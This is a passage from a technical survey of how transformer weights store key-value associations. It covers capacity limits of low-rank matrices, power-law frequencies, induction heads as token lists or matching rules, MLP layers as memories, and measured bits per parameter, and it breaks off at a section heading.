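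For a typical attention head, with rank 64 at d = 768, the same formula gives a critical value of about 0.13. This corresponds to about 8,700 pairs, compared with about 28,700 for a full matrix. The head has a sixth as many parameters but could hold almost a third as many pairs. These are limiting values and, as with full matrices, the true figures at this width may be higher.

Giorlandino and colleagues prove that a matrix of the given rank can store every pair when n log n/d² is below the critical value. The claim that no matrix of that rank can do better is proved only for the version in which each key has its own competitors. For the original problem, in which keys share competitors, it remains a conjecture, supported by experiments in which the two versions were indistinguishable at ranks d/4 and d/2. The proof that works for shared competitors cannot account for the rank limit, and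 the proof that handles the rank limit needs separate competitors.

Training is also not guaranteed to find the best low-rank matrix, because the set of matrices with limited rank is not convex and an optimizer could get stuck. In these experiments, the results with the Adam optimizer were still close to the theory. The conjecture also excludes matrices whose rank stays fixed as d grows, such as the rank-two example with 100 pairs around a circle, where the two versions clearly differ, according to the paper.

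### When the correct value only has to rank near the top

Top-1 retrieval may be too strict for a matrix in the middle of a network, since later layers can narrow down a list of candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore study a weaker criterion, the tail-average margin. The correct value passes if its score exceeds the average score of the k highest-scoring competitors, where k is a chosen fraction r of the number of competitors, rounded up.

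A value that passes must be among the top k, because the average of the k strongest competitors is at least as high as the weakest of them. But a value in the top k can still fail. Suppose k = 3, the three strongest competitors score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and the correct value scores 0.55. It ranks second but fails, because the competitors' average is 0.6. Barnfield and colleagues accept this stricter test because it is convex, which makes it possible to optimize and analyse, whereas a direct condition on the rank is not convex.

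With r fixed, the logarithm disappears from the capacity. The critical value of n/d² is

1 / E[(κ_r − G)₊²],

where G is a standard normal variable, κ_r is the average of its top fraction r, and the subscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero. In effect, each correct score begins as a random draw G from the same distribution as the competitors, and the matrix has to lift it to κ_r if it is lower. The average squared lift, multiplied by n, must not exceed d².

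The critical value is about 0.25 for r = 0.1 and about 0.12 for r = 0.01. At d = 128 these give about 4,000 and 2,000 pairs, compared with 1,160 for top-1 retrieval. Replacing κ_r with √(2 log n), the height of the single largest competitor, recovers d² ≈ 2n log n to leading order. How the two regimes join when r shrinks as n grows is still open.

Below the critical value, the criterion holds for all but a vanishing share of keys. The theory also predicts that correct values with high enough scores keep them, while the scores of all the others rise to a common floor. With n/d² = 0.28 and r = 0.15, this floor puts every correct value above roughly the 94th percentile of its competitors. The plain sum does better on a typical key, with a median near the 97th percentile, but about one key in twenty falls below the 60th. In simulations at d = 600, the trained matrix followed the predicted floor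 closely.

The guarantee is modest for large vocabularies because the list grows with the number of values. The top 1% of 50,000 tokens is 500 candidates. Such a list could be useful if later layers receive other evidence about the answer, but an attention head that has to find one position in a long context needs much closer to top-1 retrieval.

### Pairs with unequal frequencies

So far every pair has counted equally, but in text a few tokens are very common and most are rare. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies keys whose frequencies follow a power law, where the x-th most common key appears with probability proportional to x^(−β), for some β greater than 1. It measures error as the probability that a key drawn at these frequencies retrieves the wrong value. Losing a rare pair therefore adds little to the error, and the question is how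 best to divide the matrix's limited capacity among the pairs.

Their setting also differs because many keys share each value, as when many contexts call for the same next word, and this reduces the capacity. Suppose a matrix stores n keys with equal strength, spread evenly over M values. A competing value then appears in n/M of the stored pairs. Each of these pairs contributes a term of order 1/√d, since the term contains only one small inner product. Together they produce interference of about √(n/(Md)), so for fixed M, n can grow only in proportion to d. Nichani and colleagues point out that their result of nearly d² depends on each key having its own value.

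Cabannes and colleagues compared several ways of setting the strengths. With unlimited data, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error falls with d as follows:

| Strength of each pair | Error | Error for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all keys | stays high until d is comparable to the number of keys | same |
| Proportional to frequency | d^(−(β−1)/(2β)) | d^(−1/4) |
| Equal for the roughly d most common keys, zero for the rest | d^(−(β−1)) | d^(−1) |

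Weighting pairs by frequency lets the matrix store only a few of them. The most common pairs have strengths of order 1 and create interference of order 1/√d, which hides any pair whose own strength is smaller. Since the x-th most common pair has strength x^(−β), only about the first d^(1/(2β)) pairs can be recovered. With β = 2 and d = 1,000, that is about six pairs, while giving equal strengths to only the most common keys allows a number of order 1,000. Under either scheme, the error is the total frequency of the keys left out. For β = 2, making d ten times larger cuts this error by a factor of ten with equal strengths and a cutoff, but only by a factor of about 1.8 with frequency weighting.

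Apart from logarithmic factors, the cutoff scheme is the best possible among matrices with random embeddings and a strength for each key that doesn't depend on the particular vectors. This is a narrower claim than the threshold of 2 for one-to-one pairs, which covers every matrix, including those whose strengths are chosen to cancel particular overlaps.

Limited data adds a second source of error, since a model cannot store a pair that it has never seen. After T training examples, the keys that are still missing are mostly those with frequencies below 1/T, and their total frequency is of order T^(−1+1/β). For the cutoff scheme, Cabannes and colleagues prove that the two errors simply add:

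error ≈ d^(−(β−1)) + T^(−1+1/β).

With β = 2 this is 1/d + 1/√T, again up to constants. For a matrix with d = 1,000, new data therefore stops helping much after about a million examples, when the matrix's size becomes the main limit. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a third limit to this law, which applies when keys below a certain frequency are missing from the data altogether, as can happen with text generated by another model. More examples from the same source cannot remove that part of the error.

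Frequency weighting does just as badly when each key has its own value. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) found in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* that a matrix weighted by pair frequency, as happens after one step of gradient descent, again retrieves only about d^(1/(2β)) pairs. A matrix of this size can store about d² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

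### Embeddings that are not random

All of these results assume random embeddings. Some randomness in the directions helps, because exactly orthogonal vectors would eliminate interference but limit capacity to d pairs. The trained embeddings that Elhage and colleagues examined overlap more than random ones would.

For one kind of correlation, the threshold for the best matrix doesn't change at all. Giorlandino and colleagues consider Gaussian embeddings that are longer in some directions than in others, as long as no direction is missing entirely. Let Σ_u and Σ_v be the covariance matrices of the keys and values. Each key is then Σ_u^(1/2) times a vector with no preferred direction, and likewise for the values, so the score v_jᵀWu_i equals the score that the matrix

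Σ_v^(1/2) W Σ_u^(1/2)

gives to the undistorted vectors. Every choice of this new matrix corresponds to exactly one W of the same rank. Whatever the best matrix can store for undistorted embeddings, some other matrix can store for the distorted ones, so the critical value is still 2 and the low-rank values are unchanged too.

The plain sum doesn't correct for the distortion. If both keys and values lie almost entirely in a tenth of the dimensions, their typical overlaps are about three times larger, and the interference, which involves products of two overlaps, is about ten times larger. The n log n that the plain sum can handle then falls by a factor of about 100. A storage rule that works well with random embeddings could therefore fail badly with trained ones, even though a good matrix for them exists.

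That good matrix may also be impractical. To undo the distortion, it has to amplify the directions in which the embeddings are weak. If both keys and values are ten times shorter than average along some direction, W must be about a hundred times stronger there. W would then also amplify anything else the residual stream carries in that direction. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because its inputs are single clean keys. If the embeddings don't use a direction at all, the argument no longer applies, and the number of dimensions they do use replaces d.

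A shared covariance also leaves out the groups of similar tokens that one would expect in a trained vocabulary. Two keys of length one with an inner product of 0.95 differ by a vector of length about 0.32. If their values are unrelated, the matrix must respond strongly to that small difference to retrieve the right value for each key. If similar keys have similar values, the overlap does less harm, because much of what one key wrongly retrieves is close to the right value. Barnfield and colleagues leave open how much of their theory applies to embeddings other than Gaussian ones with no preferred direction.

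## Whether induction stores a list of tokens or a general matching rule

The capacity limits of a single matrix apply to arbitrary pairs, in which the key gives no information about the value. In an induction head's query-key matrix, each pair instead links a token's embedding to a remapped embedding of the same token. The matrix might store a separate entry for every token, or it might implement one rule, "match each token with its own copy", which would also work for tokens that never appeared in training.

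### How a long list becomes a rule

Write W_K² for the second-layer query-key matrix and Φ₁ for the first head's output-value matrix, which produces the remapped embeddings. In the construction of Bietti and colleagues, W_K² is the sum of w_E(k)(Φ₁w_E(k))ᵀ over all possible triggers k. Every term contains the same Φ₁, so it factors out:

W_K² = (Σ_k w_E(k) w_E(k)ᵀ) Φ₁ᵀ.

What follows is a calculation from this formula, not a result that Bietti and colleagues state. Suppose that the sum covers N tokens whose embeddings are independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d per coordinate. Each diagonal entry of the bracket adds up N squares with mean 1/d, which gives about N/d. Each off-diagonal entry adds up N products with random signs, which mostly cancel. When N is much larger than d, the bracket is therefore close to N/d times the identity matrix I, and

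W_K² ≈ (N/d) Φ₁ᵀ.

No individual token appears on the right-hand side. The list has become a linear map that approximately reverses the remapping, and N affects only its overall scale. For N = 50,000 and d = 768, N/d is about 65, and the eigenvalues of the bracket range from about 50 to 82. This spread adds very little interference.

Arbitrary pairs don't merge in this way because their contributions to one another's scores mostly cancel. In induction, each other pair k contributes a product of two overlaps to the correct score of a token a. One overlap is between the embeddings of a and k, and the other is between their remapped versions. The second is a noisy copy of the first, so the product has a positive mean of 1/d. Together the N pairs add about N/d to the correct score, while a's own entry adds 1.

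The scores of wrong tokens also grow in proportion to N, so the ratio of interference to signal stays the same. If Φ₁ is a single Gaussian matrix, a typical wrong token scores √(2/d) times as much as the correct one, or about 0.05 times at d = 768. The highest-scoring of 50,000 wrong tokens reaches about 0.24 times the correct score, so retrieval succeeds. Retrieval fails in the plain sum with 50,000 arbitrary pairs, because the highest-scoring wrong token reaches about 1.35 times the correct score.

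The value of 0.24 depends on the remapping, falling to 0.17 if Φ₁ is orthogonal and rising to 0.29 if Φ₁ is the product of two Gaussian matrices, as in Bietti and colleagues' model. Both comparisons also treat every token in the vocabulary as a competitor. With only 100 different tokens in the context, the largest competitor is at about 0.88 for arbitrary pairs and 0.15 for matched copies, so much of the difference would not show up in a short context.

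By the same estimate, matched copies don't fail until the vocabulary reaches about e^(d/4) tokens, or around 10¹⁴ at d = 128. Low rank also harms them less than it harms arbitrary pairs. In a head that compares tokens through a random 64-dimensional projection, with an orthogonal remapping, the largest score among 50,000 competitors is about 0.58. The limit for arbitrary pairs in a head of that size was about 8,700.

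### When the list does not collapse

The calculation assumes that every pair has the same strength. Suppose instead that the k-th most common token has strength 1/k. For 50,000 tokens, the strengths add up to about 11.4. The shared part of the score is 11.4/768, or about 0.015, while the most common token's own entry contributes 1. This matrix is still mostly a list of common tokens, despite its 50,000 entries. The collapse requires strength to be spread over many more than d tokens.

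Embeddings that favour some directions change the result less. The bracket approaches N times their second-moment matrix instead of a multiple of the identity. It still contains no separate entries for tokens, but matching relies most on the directions the vocabulary uses most, which increases interference.

The same reasoning applies to any set of pairs in which one linear map A turns every key into its value, because Σ(Au)uᵀ = A Σuuᵀ. For example, in the original transformer's sine-and-cosine position encoding, one rotation takes every position vector to the next, so a single map can replace the 255 pairs of neighbouring positions. The structure of independent random position vectors doesn't provide such a map.

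The induction head's output matrix is also a harder case. Bietti and colleagues draw input and output embeddings independently, so the matrix must store arbitrary pairs, and no full matrix at d = 768 can store 50,000 of them. A model of that size can copy its whole vocabulary only if the two sets of embeddings are related, most simply by using the same vectors for both, as the original transformer does. An induction circuit can therefore match tokens by a general rule and still need a stored list to output the answer.

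### Tokens outside the list

A token left out of the sum can still match its own copy because the other entries supply the shared part of the score. On average, an unlisted token scores N/d and a listed one scores 1 + N/d. The table below shows how much attention an unlisted match would get in a context of 256 positions. It assumes equal strengths, scales each matrix so that a listed match scores 10, and treats the scores at all other positions as zero.

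| Tokens in the list | Width d | Listed match | Unlisted match | Attention to an unlisted match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| 65 | 128 | 1.51 | 0.51 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 768 | 66 | 65 | 99% |

Uniform attention would give each position 0.4%, so the three-token list has practically no effect on any other token. The 50,000-token list has almost exactly the same effect on a new token as on an old one.

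When Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer of width 128 with a few fixed triggers, the induction head behaved as if it stored a short list of tokens. Their attention maps showed it attending mainly to tokens that followed earlier copies of those triggers, which included "a" and "t", and not to tokens that followed other repeated characters. They took this as a sign of a memory in the attention layer. This is good evidence that an induction head need not learn a general rule, since a multiple of Φ₁ᵀ would match every character equally well. However, they showed example sequences without measuring how often the head activated, and they also trained parts of the model that the simplified construction freezes.

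When the triggers varied from sequence to sequence, the head became active for any repeated character. In the paper's example, the only trigger is "L", yet the head also responds to repeats of other characters. Whether the retrieved character affects the prediction then depends on the rest of the model, which often uses it when ordinary character-pair statistics make it unlikely. The head's behavior fits a general matching rule, but a complete list of 65 entries would produce the same attention maps, because triggers came from the whole distribution of characters. Separating the two explanations would require excluding some characters from serving as triggers in training and testing the head on those.

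Other observations in the simplified model favour the list of tokens. After training, the scores that match each character with its own copy were uneven, and Bietti and colleagues connect the weaker ones with characters that are seldom triggers, such as capital letters. A matrix proportional to Φ₁ᵀ would give every character roughly the same score. The model also learned more slowly with random triggers than with fixed ones. They suggest that the query-key matrix needs more data because it has more tokens to store, whereas a rule learned from some tokens would apply to the rest.

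### Unfamiliar tokens in the first layer

Matching in the second layer helps only if the previous-token head has already copied the token. Wang and Sato remark that with relative positions, induction does not activate for tokens outside the training distribution. This happens because their first-layer query-key matrix stores familiar tokens instead of positions. The query in that layer is the token that receives the copy, so in "a b … a", the head copies a to b's position only if b is one of the stored tokens. With absolute positions, an unfamiliar token doesn't disrupt the first layer.

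Adding tokens to this list doesn't turn it into a rule. All of its pairs share one key, so a token's score for "one step back" is the inner product of its embedding with the sum of all the listed embeddings. For an unlisted token, this score has a random sign and a typical size of √(N/d), about 8 for N = 50,000 and d = 768. A listed token scores 1 plus noise of the same size, so nearly half of the listed tokens would get a negative score. Weighting the pairs differently can't fix this if the embeddings are random, because when N is well above 2d, almost certainly no vector has a positive inner product with all of them. Trained embeddings could avoid the problem by sharing a direction.

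### Tests outside the training distribution

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer to continue repeated segments. The vocabulary had 64 tokens, the width was 64, and each training sequence contained two copies of a segment of 10 to 19 tokens surrounded by random tokens. Some tokens were much more common than others in training. For the out-of-distribution test, they made all tokens equally common and lengthened the segment to 25 tokens.

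At first the model learned only which tokens were common. This lowered its error on familiar data but not on the new test. Around step 2,000, both errors dropped sharply. At the same time, the product of the second layer's query-key matrix and the first layer's output-value matrix developed a strong diagonal. Song and colleagues describe this product as a multiple of the identity plus noise. A one-layer model learned only token frequencies.

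This result shows that the model's copying still works when length and frequency change. It doesn't show that the model learned a rule that applies to new tokens, because the test used the same 64 tokens as training, and a model that had stored a complete list of them would also pass. The diagonal doesn't distinguish a rule from a list either. For a list of 64 random embeddings at width 64, the diagonal entries of Σw_E(k)w_E(k)ᵀ are about eight times as large as the typical off-diagonal entry, so this matrix also looks like a multiple of the identity plus noise.

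Song and colleagues also restricted the repeated segments to a fixed pool. With fewer than 740 segments, the model failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps, although with small pools it could memorize the segments and do well on familiar data. The heads of a model trained on 100 segments did not follow the repetition in a new sequence. Even 100 segments contain well over a thousand tokens, so missing tokens probably did not cause the failure. The model seems to have stored something closer to whole segments, unlike the list in Bietti and colleagues' construction.

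Tokens outside the training distribution provide a more direct test. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) reports that a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on problems that require two matching steps, reached 100% accuracy on familiar data and over 82% on out-of-distribution data. For the out-of-distribution tokens, the table of matching scores still had a diagonal structure similar to an identity matrix. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) also attributes strong out-of-distribution generalization to same-token matching. These results are better evidence for a rule than tests with familiar tokens, but they don't show that the model learned a rule directly during training, because a long list has the same effect once the number of trained tokens is large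 compared with the width.

### A shared subspace in language models

Song and colleagues propose that, in a language model with many heads, the previous-token heads write their copies of tokens into a common low-dimensional subspace, from which the induction heads read. They call this the common bridge representation hypothesis. Without a shared subspace, each previous-token head could remap tokens differently, and an induction head would then need a separate set of keys for each one.

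One experiment exchanged matrices between heads in pretrained models, including the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Screening left an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads. Shuffling the query-key matrices among the induction heads, or the output-value matrices among the previous-token heads, changed the probability of correct copying only mildly. Replacing these matrices with ones from random other heads reduced the probability significantly.

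If each head used an independent random remapping, matching would fail after such a shuffle. A query-key matrix built for Φ₁ would compare a token's embedding with Φ₁ᵀΦ₁′w_E(k), where Φ₁′ is another head's output-value matrix, and for independent matrices the result is only noise. The heads must therefore use similar remappings. The simplified model, with its frozen random Φ₁, cannot show this because it has only one previous-token head.

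In another experiment, Song and colleagues estimated the shared subspace from the query-key matrices of the induction heads and edited a quarter of all heads. The subspace had 50 dimensions for GPT-2, out of 768, and a twentieth of the model's width for the others. Copying accuracy fell slightly when the edited heads could use only the shared subspace, but heavily when they could use everything except that subspace.

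A matching rule could plausibly work in 50 dimensions. Random vectors projected onto 50 dimensions have typical overlaps of 0.14, so with 100 different tokens in the context, the largest competitor would score about 0.43 times as high as the correct token. An arbitrary list for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would not fit in a matrix of that rank if each token's match had to outscore all the others. Song and colleagues also identified induction heads by how they attended to repeated blocks of uniformly random tokens. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so a list weighted heavily towards common tokens would do badly on such blocks. The results favour a shared matching rule over separate lists, though every token in these tests belonged to the model's own vocabulary.

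Their tests with unusual symbols have the same limitation, because Llama2-70B had tokens for the symbols even though the combinations were new. They replaced names and objects in arithmetic word problems with strings such as "@%", and the model solved 87% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 10% when they set the attention of 250 induction heads to zero, and to 76% when they did the same to 250 random heads.

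### What the list description adds

Removing a single pair shows the difference between the two descriptions most clearly. Subtracting w_E(a)(Φ₁w_E(a))ᵀ from W_K² lowers the matching score of token a by about 1. In the three-token list at width 128, the score falls from 1.02 to 0.02, and the head stops matching token a but still matches the other two. With 50,000 equally strong pairs at width 768, the score falls from about 66 to 65, and the head matches token a almost as before. Switching off token a alone would require subtracting its pair about 66 times, which amounts to adding an exception to a rule.

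The list description and the general rule predict different behavior when the stored strength is concentrated on about as many tokens as the matrix has dimensions, or fewer. If the head stores a list, it should match unlisted tokens weakly, match common triggers more strongly than rare ones, and stop matching a token when its pair is removed. Bietti and colleagues' fixed-trigger model and their uneven diagonal fall in this range. When the strength is spread evenly over many more tokens than dimensions, the list and the rule are the same matrix up to small noise, so no test of matching can show which one the model stores.

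## Sums of vectors as input, and MLP layers as memories

The keys so far were mostly single vectors, but the states in a transformer are sums of vectors. In the induction circuit, the state at b's position holds the embedding of b, a positional embedding and the remapped embedding of a. Any matrix applied to this state multiplies all three at once.

### How a matrix treats a sum

Matrix multiplication is linear, so

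W(u_i + u_j) = Wu_i + Wu_j.

W is linear, so its output for a sum of vectors is the sum of its outputs for each vector. If W stores a pair for u_i but none for u_j, Wu_j is only noise, and the output is close to Wu_i. The induction head's query-key matrix can therefore respond to the remapped embedding of a, while the other two vectors add only noise. With 65 stored pairs at d = 128, each of those two vectors shifts a score by about 0.11, compared with 1 for the wanted pair. Bietti and colleagues found that trained memories often respond to one embedding in the sum and filter out the rest as noise.

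They also point out the cost of linearity. The answers to u_i and u_j determine the answer to their sum, so a matrix cannot tie the combination to a new value of its own. Four facts, adapted from an example by Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, are enough to make a matrix fail:

| | was born in | worked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Boston | New York |
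| Alice | New York | Boston |

Suppose that the input is the sum of a person's embedding and a relation's embedding. Let D(x) be the score of Boston minus the score of New York when W receives x. To get all four facts right, W has to satisfy

D(Jack) + D(born) > 0,

D(Alice) + D(worked) > 0,

D(Jack) + D(worked) < 0,

D(Alice) + D(born) < 0.

Adding the first two lines shows that the four numbers have a positive sum, while adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative. No matrix can satisfy both conditions, so at least one fact comes out wrong. Interference shrinks as d grows, but this failure occurs for every d and any choice of embeddings.

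Other sets of facts don't cause this problem. Suppose W links each country to its capital and its president, and links the word "capital" to every capital. For the inputs "France" and "capital", Paris scores 2 and every other name scores at most 1. Adding the scores works here because no name is both a capital and a president.

### Thresholds that detect combinations

An MLP layer can store the four facts because it applies a non-linear function between its two matrices. Leaving out the constant output vector, and using the same threshold b for every key, the layer computes

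F(x) = Σ_i v_i σ(u_iᵀx − b), with σ(z) = max(0, z).

The keys u_i are the rows of the first matrix and the values v_i are the columns of the second, so each hidden unit holds one key and one value. Without σ and b, the formula reduces to the linear memory Σ v_i u_iᵀ applied to x.

The threshold removes small overlaps before they can add up. At d = 128, the wanted key has an inner product of 1 with the input, and the others about 0.09. With b = 0.5, every unit except the wanted one contributes exactly zero.

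One MLP unit can store "Jack was born in Boston" if its key is the sum of the embeddings of "Jack" and "born", its value is Boston's output embedding, and its threshold is 1.5. When the input contains both parts, its inner product with the key is about 2 and the unit is active. When the input contains only one, as for Jack's workplace or Alice's birthplace, the inner product is about 1 and the unit stays off. Four such units store all four facts. Chance overlaps between embeddings shift these inner products by 0.15 to 0.18 at this width, so errors are rare in a small store but occur in a large one.

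This scheme uses many weights. Each unit has 2d weights, which is 1,536 at d = 768, and a layer of the usual width 4d could hold only 3,072 facts. The best linear matrix of the same width needs about 20 weights per pair.

Huang and colleagues describe a related layer that squares each inner product instead of applying a threshold. Their embeddings are exactly orthogonal. Each pair of subject and answer has one unit, whose key is the subject plus all relations that link the two and whose value is the answer. Given Jack and "born", the unit for Jack and Boston matches both parts of the input and adds 2² = 4 to Boston's score. New York gets 1 from the unit for Jack and New York, which matches "Jack", and 1 from the unit for Alice and New York, which matches "born". Boston therefore scores 4 and New York 2, whereas both would score 2 without squaring.

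Two more units for each pair of subject and answer let the layer retrieve any missing member of a fact from the other two, so its width is three times the number of subjects times the number of answers. A thousand of each would require three million units. The construction also assumes that each relation gives every subject a different answer. If ten other people were born in New York, their units would add ten points to New York and outweigh the 4 points for Boston.

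Retrieving a relation from a subject and an answer is useful when a prompt gives examples, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model can retrieve the relation from the examples and then use it to retrieve the missing answer. Huang and colleagues froze the MLP and trained only part of the attention layer to do this, and eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

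### What the keys and values of a trained MLP respond to

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an MLP layer can be read as keys and values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain, and later work usually takes the interpretation from them. Their formula omits the bias terms, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them. Each key's bias can act as its threshold.

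Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer language model with d = 1,024 and 4,096 hidden units per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer and, for each key, collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word. Higher layers had more semantic patterns, such as text about television shows.

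The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues scored the whole vocabulary against each value vector and checked whether the top token matched the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. Agreement was near zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. This is well above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values in the upper layers still did not match. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may use a different embedding space, in which case scores against the output embeddings would mean little there.

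A single unit also rarely determines the output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction matched none of its values' top predictions. A trained MLP can therefore have interpretable keys without storing one fact in each unit.

### Facts in attention or in the MLP

Nichani and colleagues used a synthetic task to study how many facts a transformer can hold if each fact doesn't need its own unit. Each sequence contains one subject and one relation at random places among noise tokens, and finishes with an end token. The subject might be a country and the relation "capital" or "president". The model has to find the subject and relation and predict the answer. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts to store.

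Nichani and colleagues prove that one attention layer can solve the task without an MLP. Each head handles some of the subjects and relations. Its query-key matrix pairs these tokens with the end token, so the head attends to them and ignores the noise tokens. Its output-value matrix maps each subject and each relation to the sum of its possible answers. The correct answer gets a contribution from both, so it scores highest, as Paris does above. The proof assumes that different relations have separate sets of answers. On the four facts about Jack and Alice, which violate this assumption, the construction would leave Boston and New York tied.

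In the second construction, the heads only collect the subject and relation embeddings, and the MLP maps their sum x to the answer. For each stored key u_i, the layer approximately computes the overlap u_iᵀx raised to a power k. This shrinks small overlaps (0.09 squared is about 0.008) but leaves an overlap of 1 unchanged. It also favours full matches over partial ones. With k = 4, a match on both subject and relation counts 2⁴ = 16 and a match on only one counts 1⁴ = 1, so ten people with the same birthplace no longer outweigh the correct answer.

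Either the attention weights or the MLP weights can hold the facts, and in both cases the number of weights needed can grow almost in proportion to S × R. But apart from logarithmic factors, the attention-only version also needs a width d of at least R and at least D, the largest number of different answers to one relation, and its heads need a combined dimension of at least S + R. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 possible answers to each relation, it needs on the order of a million attention weights to store 10,000 facts. The MLP needs only on the order of 10,000 weights, besides those that the heads use to find the subject and relation. Attention stores facts efficiently when there are at least D relations.

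The experiments agreed with the theory. Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on facts with equal numbers of subjects and relations and eight possible answers per relation. The number of facts a model could recall with at least 99% accuracy grew linearly with its parameter count. For a fixed set of 1,024 facts, extra MLP weights could replace attention weights and vice versa, as long as enough attention weights remained to find the subject and relation. Since the relations had separate answers here too, these results don't show that attention can replace the MLP for facts like those about Jack and Alice.

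Nichani and colleagues also show that, with many subjects, storing every fact takes at least S × R × log₂ D bits, plus a smaller number to record which answers belong to each relation. Both constructions come within logarithmic factors of this limit when the number of weights is close to the number of facts.

### More compact constructions

Logarithmic factors can be large at realistic sizes. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a construction with a better guarantee. Their layer multiplies the input by two random matrices A and G, multiplies the results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix B:

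F(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx).

Let φ(x) = Ax ⊙ Gx, a vector of length m. B is the sum Σ v_i φ(u_i)ᵀ, the same rule as in a correlation matrix memory but with φ(u_i) as the key. The inner product of φ(u_i) and φ(x) is approximately proportional to (u_iᵀx)², so the layer squares overlaps without a separate unit for each pair.

For n facts with random embeddings, the correct value beats every competitor by at least

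1 − C√(n log n/(md)),

where C is a constant and the scores are scaled so that the wanted pair contributes about 1. The margin stays positive if the number of weights grows as n log n. This is the best possible rate when each weight holds a fixed number of bits. The construction itself needs more bits per weight as n grows, which adds another logarithmic factor to the total.

For the same number of facts, a version that fits A, G and B to the particular keys and values by least squares needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the MLP construction of Nichani and colleagues, but about 6 to 10 times more than an MLP trained by gradient descent. The basic construction needs even more parameters when the embeddings are crowded or poorly separated.

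Garcia and colleagues also prove that every MLP of this general type is a Hebbian memory once its features have been rescaled. Take n inputs x_i, let y_i = Bφ(x_i) be the layer's outputs, and let Σ̂ be the average of φ(x_i)φ(x_i)ᵀ. If Σ̂ is invertible, then

(1/n) Σ_i y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(z) = B Σ̂ Σ̂⁻¹ φ(z) = Bφ(z)

for every input z. The identity holds for any network and any large enough set of inputs, whether or not the network has learned a fact. Like the statement that every matrix is a sum of outer products, it provides a useful form for calculations but no evidence about what a trained MLP stores.

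Garcia and colleagues' experiments with complete transformers are more informative. An attention layer never outputs a key without noise, because it also gives some weight to irrelevant tokens. When they placed an MLP behind an attention layer, the MLP stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin was positive, but the transformer answered reliably only when that margin was well above zero. In this setting, their best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP to store the same number of facts.

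*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tests whether a transformer uses such an MLP. The test trains the transformer around a frozen MLP, then replaces that MLP with one that stores different facts. If the answers change to match the new facts, the original facts were in the MLP and not in the attention weights. Four design choices were together enough for this to work: shared embeddings for the transformer and the MLP, no residual connections, a frozen normalization step before the MLP, and value and output matrices fixed to the identity. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions, and Garcia and colleagues limit their results to constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers.

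### Measured storage in bits per parameter

Facts differ in how much information they contain, so bits are a better unit than facts for comparing models. At the threshold for top-1 retrieval, d² = 2n log n, a linear matrix stores which of n values belongs to each of n keys. This takes about n log₂ n bits, or about 0.72 bits per matrix entry. The plain sum stores a quarter as much, 0.18 bits per entry, and an MLP with one fact per unit at d = 768 stores about 0.01.

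In the most recent measurement of trained transformers, capacity per parameter is close to that of the best linear matrix. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer transformers to memorize random labels for four-token inputs, and found that capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. Learning slowed as the labels filled more of that capacity. By their fitted formula, memorizing the labels takes about 37 passes through the data when they fill a tenth of the estimated capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half.

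Other estimates are higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual recall to estimate undisclosed parameter counts, puts capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on two earlier studies. The upper part of this range comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), in which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no general pattern to learn. They calculated how many bits the trained model saves in encoding the strings, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in each weight don't store data.

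The figure of 2 bits comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which used synthetic facts. Models reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, even without MLP layers. This fits the finding that attention weights can take over storage. Reducing the models' weights to 8 bits after training did not lower capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

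The three figures measure different things. Song and Ye adapted the method of Morris and colleagues but found less than a quarter of the capacity. One plausible reason is that a model has to memorize every token in a random string, whereas each of Song and Ye's inputs has only one label. Differences in architecture and training may matter too. None of the figures is a universal constant, but all are far above 0.01. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter must therefore spread most facts over many units and use each unit for many facts.

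### Writing one fact into an MLP

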